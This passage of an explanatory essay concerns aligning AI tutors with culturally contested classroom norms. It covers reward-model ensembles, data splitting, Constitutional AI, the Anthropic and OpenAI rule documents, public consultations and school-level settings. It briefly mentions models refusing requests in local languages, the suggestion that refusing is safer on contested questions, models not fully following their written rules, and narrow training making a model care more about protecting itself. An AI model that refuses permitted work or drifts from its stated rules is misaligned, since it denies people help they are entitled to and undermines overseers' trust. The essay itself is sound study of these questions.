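C ranks first only if w is above two thirds. A pupil with a w of 0.8 gets C, and a pupil with a w of 0.5 gets M. The system has to learn only one number about each pupil, so a few comparisons may be enough.

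There is little evidence about how well either method works in classrooms. Oh and colleagues point out that researchers have tested both largely on synthetic preferences or preferences between images. The published results also average over users, so they can't show whether the methods work equally well in each country. A model can predict most people's preferences well and still do badly for a small community whose preferences don't fit any of the model's prototypes.

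### Ensembles that reproduce the disagreement

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, need neither group labels nor annotator identities. They fit several reward models, give each a weight, and let them vote on every pair. The predicted share for answer y over answer z is

p̂(y ≻ z) = total weight of the reward models that score y above z

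An ensemble of reward models is pairwise calibrated if, for each pair of responses, the share of models that score the first response higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. The ensemble's error is the average of (p̂ − p)² over pairs, where p̂ is the models' share and p is the annotators' share.

In the classroom example, two reward models are enough to reproduce all three results exactly. One has a weight of 0.6 and ranks the answers C, M, D. The other has a weight of 0.4 and ranks them M, D, C. Together they give 60% for C over M, 60% for C over D and 100% for M over D. The single Bradley–Terry fit was off by about 18 points on each.

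The reward models won't always correspond to real groups. If annotators split evenly on every pair of answers, half might rank the answers C, M, D and the other half D, M, C. But the same data could come from half ranking them M, D, C and the other half C, D, M. Halpern and colleagues therefore aim for any ensemble that fits the shares and don't claim to recover the actual groups.

The number of reward models needed provably depends on the error allowed, not on the number of annotators. A simple version of the argument uses random sampling. If k randomly chosen annotators each supply a reward function, the expected squared error on a pair of responses is p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share of annotators who prefer the first response. This is at most 1/(4k), so 25 annotators keep the expected squared error at 0.01 or less, however large the population. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble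 is much harder, and no efficient method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

The method builds the ensemble one reward model at a time. The first model learns from the annotators' vote shares, and each later one learns from the gap between those shares and the current ensemble's prediction. After adding each model, the method resets all the weights. Each additional model requires another round of fine-tuning.

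The team tested this on four datasets with several judgements per pair, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Ensembles of two to four reward models often had lower error than is possible for any single model that gives a yes-or-no verdict on each pair. The gains tapered off at around six models.

That comparison slightly favors the ensemble. On a 60-to-40 split, a yes-or-no verdict has a squared error of at least 0.16, but an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also predict 60%. In the classroom example, the Bradley–Terry fit has an average error of about 0.03, compared with 0.11 for the best single ranking and 0 for the ensemble. The yes-or-no comparison still has some practical relevance, because a policy trained with a small β behaves much more like a fixed ranking than a 60-to-40 prediction. Halpern and colleagues didn't report results by culture, and one of their four datasets used scores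 from models instead of people's votes.

Developers can train one policy on each reward model, then merge all the policies' answers into one reply (the Overton form), pick the policy that fits a stated preference (steerable), or draw one at random according to the weights (distributional). Halpern and colleagues add that mirroring the population may be wrong for highly contested questions, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer, though apparently neutral wording can also be biased.

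### When splitting the data pays

Critics of these methods worry most about stereotyping, such as a tutor that advises every pupil in Chennai to accept correction. Telling a model to "answer as an Indian teacher would" makes this worse, and Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that such instructions often produce inconsistent or stereotyped replies. Supporters can answer that a reward model trained on local people's choices at least reflects what some of them want, and that a merged model also imposes a norm, usually an unstated one. Testing can partly settle the choice between separate and merged models. Developers can split by country if a country's own reward model predicts the choices of new people from that country better than a model trained on an equally large mixed sample. They should test each norm separately, since a country may differ from others on monitoring but not on deference.

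A country's reward model still merges the preferences of many people, so it has the same Borda problem within that country. Adding more groups helps only if the new groups separate people who disagree. For each contested norm, developers can compare how much preferences differ between countries, regions, types of school and home languages, then split by whichever shows the largest difference. If none of these differences is large but people within each group still disagree, a small ensemble or a setting for each person will probably serve them better than another demographic label.

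Every split also leaves less data for each model. Suppose two communities supply n people each, and the shares that prefer B to A differ by d. Estimating one community's share from its own members gives an expected squared error of about p(1 − p)/n. Merging the two halves this error but adds a bias of d/2. Splitting is therefore more accurate if

n > 2p(1 − p) / d²

With p near 0.5, a gap of 20 percentage points justifies a split once each community has about 13 people. A gap of 10 points requires 50 people, and a gap of 5 points requires 200. These are break-even points, so a developer who wants to be confident needs more people. Each person who judged the norm counts only once, because 67 judgements by one person are not 67 independent views. For smaller samples, fine-tuning a shared model is a sensible compromise because it keeps what the communities have in common.

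Separate reward models help only if the tutor applies the right one to each pupil. No published study seems to have measured how often assistants misjudge a user's culture, but the two populations described earlier show how low the error rate must be for separate models to beat a single answer. In the first population, giving every pupil her own camp's favourite answer is worth 1 to everybody, while giving everyone M is worth 0.94 on average. A deferential pupil who wrongly gets C gets no value from it. If the tutor's error rate is the same for both camps, separate models beat M only when the tutor misjudges fewer than 13% of pupils. In the second population, where the best single answer is C, the limit is 7%. A tutor that went by country alone would misjudge 40% of pupils in a country that splits 60 to 40.

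The pupil's own choices are better evidence. Suppose members of each camp pick their own side 80% of the time, the camps are equally common, and the choices are independent. Guessing a pupil's camp from one choice then has a 20% chance of error, but guessing from three choices on the same side has less than a 2% chance. Asking the pupil directly is simpler, and a school could also choose the setting. Until the tutor has good evidence, it should give the answer that does the least harm if the guess is wrong. In the first population, that answer is M.

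Even a correct guess can do harm by reinforcing what a pupil already believes. Halpern and colleagues, in their survey of social choice, warn that personalised models may narrow people's information and confirm their existing views. A pupil from a deferential family might never learn that she could question a teacher, and one from an argumentative family might never learn when it is wiser to listen. The ensemble paper describes using a small number of reward models as a partial safeguard, because it prevents extreme tailoring. However, even with three policies, a pupil can see only one view if she always gets the same policy.

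When a pupil asks for advice on a contested norm, the tutor could give the recommendation that fits the pupil's stated preference and then briefly explain what people elsewhere would do. This combines steering with Overton pluralism and adds only a sentence or two. Developers should not split the data for questions with a right answer.

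## Settling a contested norm by written rule, public consultation or school setting

Merged and separate reward models both infer a norm from people's choices between answers. Developers can instead write the norm down and train the language model to follow it, or let a school supply it as an instruction. Somebody still has to choose the rule, but one such as "Help pupils put their doubts to the teacher as a question" settles the history-teacher case openly, and parents who dislike it know exactly what to object to.

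### How a written norm reaches the model

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. A language model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle and rewrites it, and developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. A model then picks the answer in each of many pairs that better fits a principle, and developers use these choices as labels for RLHF. The original experiment used this method for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness.

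In this method, a single model replaces the human annotators and labels answers according to a written principle. If the principle favours the respectful question (M), the model will pick M over open objection (C) nearly every time, and the data will not show the 60-to-40 split between the two camps. If the principle is only to choose "the more respectful answer", the model's own leaning about what respect requires settles the norm.

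In the post announcing its 2026 constitution, Anthropic says that its model, Claude, uses the constitution to write training data, including rankings of possible answers. OpenAI trains a model to reason from written rules before it answers, a technique called deliberative alignment. A second model that can read the rules scores the result.

A school or software company can also put the norm in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. This needs no further training, but it works only if the developer has trained the model to accept instructions on that point.

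### What Anthropic and OpenAI leave open

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* mostly explains aims and reasons, because the company generally prefers good judgement to strict rules. It warns that training a model to follow a narrow rule can change its behaviour more broadly. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. Developers of an AI tutor face the same risk if they write the rule "always refer distressed pupils to a counsellor".

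On political, religious and other controversial subjects, the authors note that "what's considered appropriate may vary across regions and cultures". They want Claude to offer several perspectives by default where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus", but add that "operators may wish to alter these default behaviors". Operators are organisations that build products on Claude, such as a company that sells a tutor to schools.

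Several of these adjustments matter in a classroom. An operator can turn off balanced perspectives for debate practice, or stop users from changing the language of the replies. A user can ask for extremely blunt feedback, which Claude doesn't give by default. Anthropic also says that, whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with, give basic safety information when a life is at risk, and refuse to deceive users in ways that could seriously harm them. A school therefore shouldn't be able to make the tutor promise a pupil privacy while forwarding her messages to a teacher.

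In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI similarly separates hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, from defaults, which they can. Defaults about tone can shift with the context, but defaults about truthfulness or objectivity change only on explicit instruction. Further safeguards apply to users under 18. OpenAI wrote in the April 2025 edition of its *Model Spec* that the defaults "will not work for all users and contexts".

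OpenAI argues that more intelligent models will still need written rules, because models often face questions with "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". Publishing the rules also helps people tell whether a behaviour is intended or a mistake. If an AI tutor keeps telling pupils in Chennai to object openly, the school can check the published rules to see whether the developer intended it.

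### Who proposes the principles and who drops them

Written principles come from groups of people too, so somebody has to combine their views. Amanda Askell wrote most of Anthropic's constitution, with contributions from other staff and several Claude models. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the company's written principles, dozens of people have written parts of them, and a group from several departments approves the final version. Public consultation brings in outsiders, but the organisers still make many of the decisions.

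In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 American adults used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers supplied some opening statements, removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, and turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution of 75 principles. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution at the time.

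The researchers then trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two did about equally well on language and math tests, and the public model showed less social bias on a standard benchmark. The experiment showed that a consultation can produce usable principles, though people outside the United States might have written different ones.

Polis groups voters by how they vote, and in this exercise it found two groups. The organisers selected statements by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement, so a statement needed support from both. The table applies this rule to invented votes from the two classroom camps.

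| A tutor should help the pupil to... | Objection camp (60) agrees | Deference camp (40) agrees | Overall | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| object openly | 95% | 10% | 61% | 0.10 |
| ask a respectful question | 90% | 95% | 92% | 0.86 |
| accept the teacher's account | 5% | 80% | 35% | 0.04 |

These votes fit the first of the two populations described earlier, in which both camps value M highly. In the second population, the objection camp would mostly reject M and the deference camp would mostly accept C, so C would get the high product. Asking people whether they can accept each answer therefore distinguishes the two populations, which comparisons between answers could not do when annotators were perfectly consistent.

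The rule is less useful when neither camp can accept the other's answer. Every statement about the norm then has a low product and drops out, so the constitution doesn't cover it. In the American exercise, this happened to a statement that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and to one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. A model trained on the remaining principles will still answer questions about these subjects, but its answers will depend on its earlier training. Organisers should publish the statements that divided people, because they concern norms that still need a decision.

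OpenAI's consultation started from an existing text, its Model Spec. In February 2025, OpenAI reported pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the views of over 1,000 people worldwide with the Spec. Participants ranked possible answers to prompts that involved value judgements, and a model ranked the same answers according to the Spec. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the participants originally came from more than 50 countries, and agreement with the Spec was 80%.

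An overall figure of 80% is weak evidence about any one norm. If a tenth of the prompts concerned contested norms, agreement could be only 50% on those and 83% on the rest, and still be 80% overall. The sample also averages about 20 people per country of origin, so the margin of error for a single country is about 22 percentage points.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals for changing the Spec. It adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki. The participants' rankings were therefore advisory. In March 2026, OpenAI said it was still investing in collective alignment.

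### What teachers already do by hand

When nobody has adjusted a model for local schools, teachers do that work themselves. Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *How K-12 Teachers Adapt Generative AI to Local Classroom Demands*, interviewed 30 teachers, ten each in South Africa, Taiwan and the United States. They define cultural distance as the gap between what a model produces by default and what a particular classroom needs, and judge it by how much effort a teacher puts into closing the gap and whether that effort succeeds. The table shows how many teachers described each kind of case.

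| Task or obstacle | Effort and result | South Africa | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages to parents and pupils | Small edits, usable | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Engaging class activities | Small edits, usable | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Test questions | Much reworking, usable | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Activities based on local culture | Much reworking, usable | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Missing local languages and traditions | Nothing usable | 7 | 1 | 0 |
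| Questions blocked by policy | Nothing usable | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Some mismatches were about grade level rather than country. One American teacher found the test questions too easy for high school, while another got algebra for eight-year-olds. Teachers fixed these problems by rewriting prompts, pasting in textbook passages or editing the questions themselves. Some used products made for schools, which needed less correction. A South African English teacher found the models vague about local culture, so she added her own comparisons with marriage customs to a lesson on Shakespeare.

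Xiao and colleagues classed a case as impossible only if several strategies had failed, or if a product rule or school ban blocked the request. Seven of the ten South African teachers described missing languages or local knowledge. Models gave wrong answers or refused requests in some local languages, and some teachers went back to English or stopped using AI for the task. A ministry that simply instructed a tutor to "teach in Sepedi" would meet the same obstacle, because the instruction would not supply knowledge the model lacks.

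The sample consisted of frequent users, many with an interest in culture, so it probably missed teachers who had given up. The counts also don't show how common each problem is in a country, and none of the six categories directly measures deference or monitoring. But the interviews do show that teachers do the extra work when a default doesn't fit. If 500 teachers each spend ten minutes a week correcting the same default, together they spend about 83 hours a week on a correction that a ministry or developer could make once.

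### Dividing the decisions in a school system

A school system can plan this division before it buys a tutor.

1. List the contested norms as specific choices. "Respect for teachers" is too vague to test, but "Should the tutor help a pupil contradict her teacher in class?" isn't.
2. Remove the choices that law or child safety has already settled, such as the European ban on inferring pupils' emotions from their faces. Questions of fact also come off the list.
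3. Give each remaining choice to the developer, ministry, school, teacher or pupil. The lowest level that can decide without imposing the result on somebody else is a sensible starting point.
4. Write each setting as an instruction with examples of good and bad replies, and record who chose it and when it comes up for review.
5. Test whether the setting changes the tutor's behaviour.

One possible division looks like this:

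| Choice | Who decides | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| When to alert an adult that a pupil may be in danger | Ministry, within the law | Nobody below can switch it off |
| Who may read ordinary chats | School, with pupils and parents represented | The tutor tells the pupil who can read them |
| How to advise a pupil who doubts her teacher | School | The tutor still corrects factual errors, and the pupil can ask for other views |
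| Whether an essay must use the standard language | Teacher, for each assignment | Dialect doesn't lower the mark for content |
| How blunt feedback should be | Pupil | No insults |
| What happens if nobody has chosen | Developer | The developer publishes the default |

A teacher doesn't decide alone who can read pupils' chats, because access gives teachers information and reduces pupils' privacy. A pupil can choose how blunt the assistant is with her, because that choice affects hardly anyone else.

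The last step matters because writing a setting down doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. OpenAI admits that its models don't fully follow the Model Spec. Training can lag behind the text, accidentally teach the wrong behaviour or miss unusual cases, and models can generalise in unexpected ways. The company has published test scenarios for the Spec, but a school's own settings need separate tests.

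Suppose a school can set its tutor to "encourage pupils to object in class" or "advise pupils to raise doubts privately". Testers collect 200 replies under each setting and 200 with no setting. The tutor recommends objecting in class in 90% of replies under the first setting, 60% under the second and 85% with none. The two settings differ by 30 points, with a margin of error of about 8, so the choice of setting has some effect. But a school that chose the private approach would still get the opposite advice most of the time. It should ask the developer for further training or a different model before telling parents that the setting works.

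The testers should also check for side effects. A tutor told to respect teachers may stop correcting a teacher's arithmetic, and one told to respect privacy may stop alerting adults to danger. They should repeat the test in every language the school uses, in long conversations, and with pupils who claim that the teacher has changed the rules.

### Local injustice and imported defaults

Local control lets whoever runs a school build their prejudices into the tutor. A school could set the tutor to discourage girls from questioning male teachers, treat a minority's language as incorrect, or report pupils who criticise the head. Anthropic's protections include a refusal to help with illegal discrimination or unauthorised data collection, but this helps little where local law permits either. Its broader rules on users' dignity and basic interests may still apply, though they leave more to Claude's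 judgement.

A single global default can also overrule more people than local rules would. In the earlier example, families favour open objection 80 to 20 in half of a country's schools and oppose it 80 to 20 in the other half. One national rule overrules half of all families, while letting each school follow its majority overrules only 20%. The families who are still overruled may be worse off in one respect, because the people who outvoted them now run their children's school. Nobody has to be overruled on a norm that each pupil can decide for herself, such as the bluntness of feedback.

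These drawbacks suggest allowing local choice within common minimum standards, which should be strictest where the people choosing gain power over pupils. If one American company wrote those standards, they would themselves be an imported default. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every member state except the United States has ratified, is a better starting point. It gives children a right to express their views in matters that affect them, protection from arbitrary interference with their privacy, and, if they belong to a linguistic minority or are indigenous, a right to use their own language. States disagree about how to apply these rights. The Convention doesn't settle whether a pupil should contradict her teacher in class, but it does count against a tutor that tells her never to question a teacher.

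Who reviews the local settings also matters. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt draw on feminist philosophy of science to argue that marginalised groups can notice problems that others miss, because they know a community both as insiders and as outsiders. A committee of senior teachers might think a rule against dialect simply requires good English. A pupil who speaks the dialect at home could explain what happens when the tutor corrects her diary. She also needs a way to appeal to someone outside the school, since the committee can listen to her and still vote for the rule.
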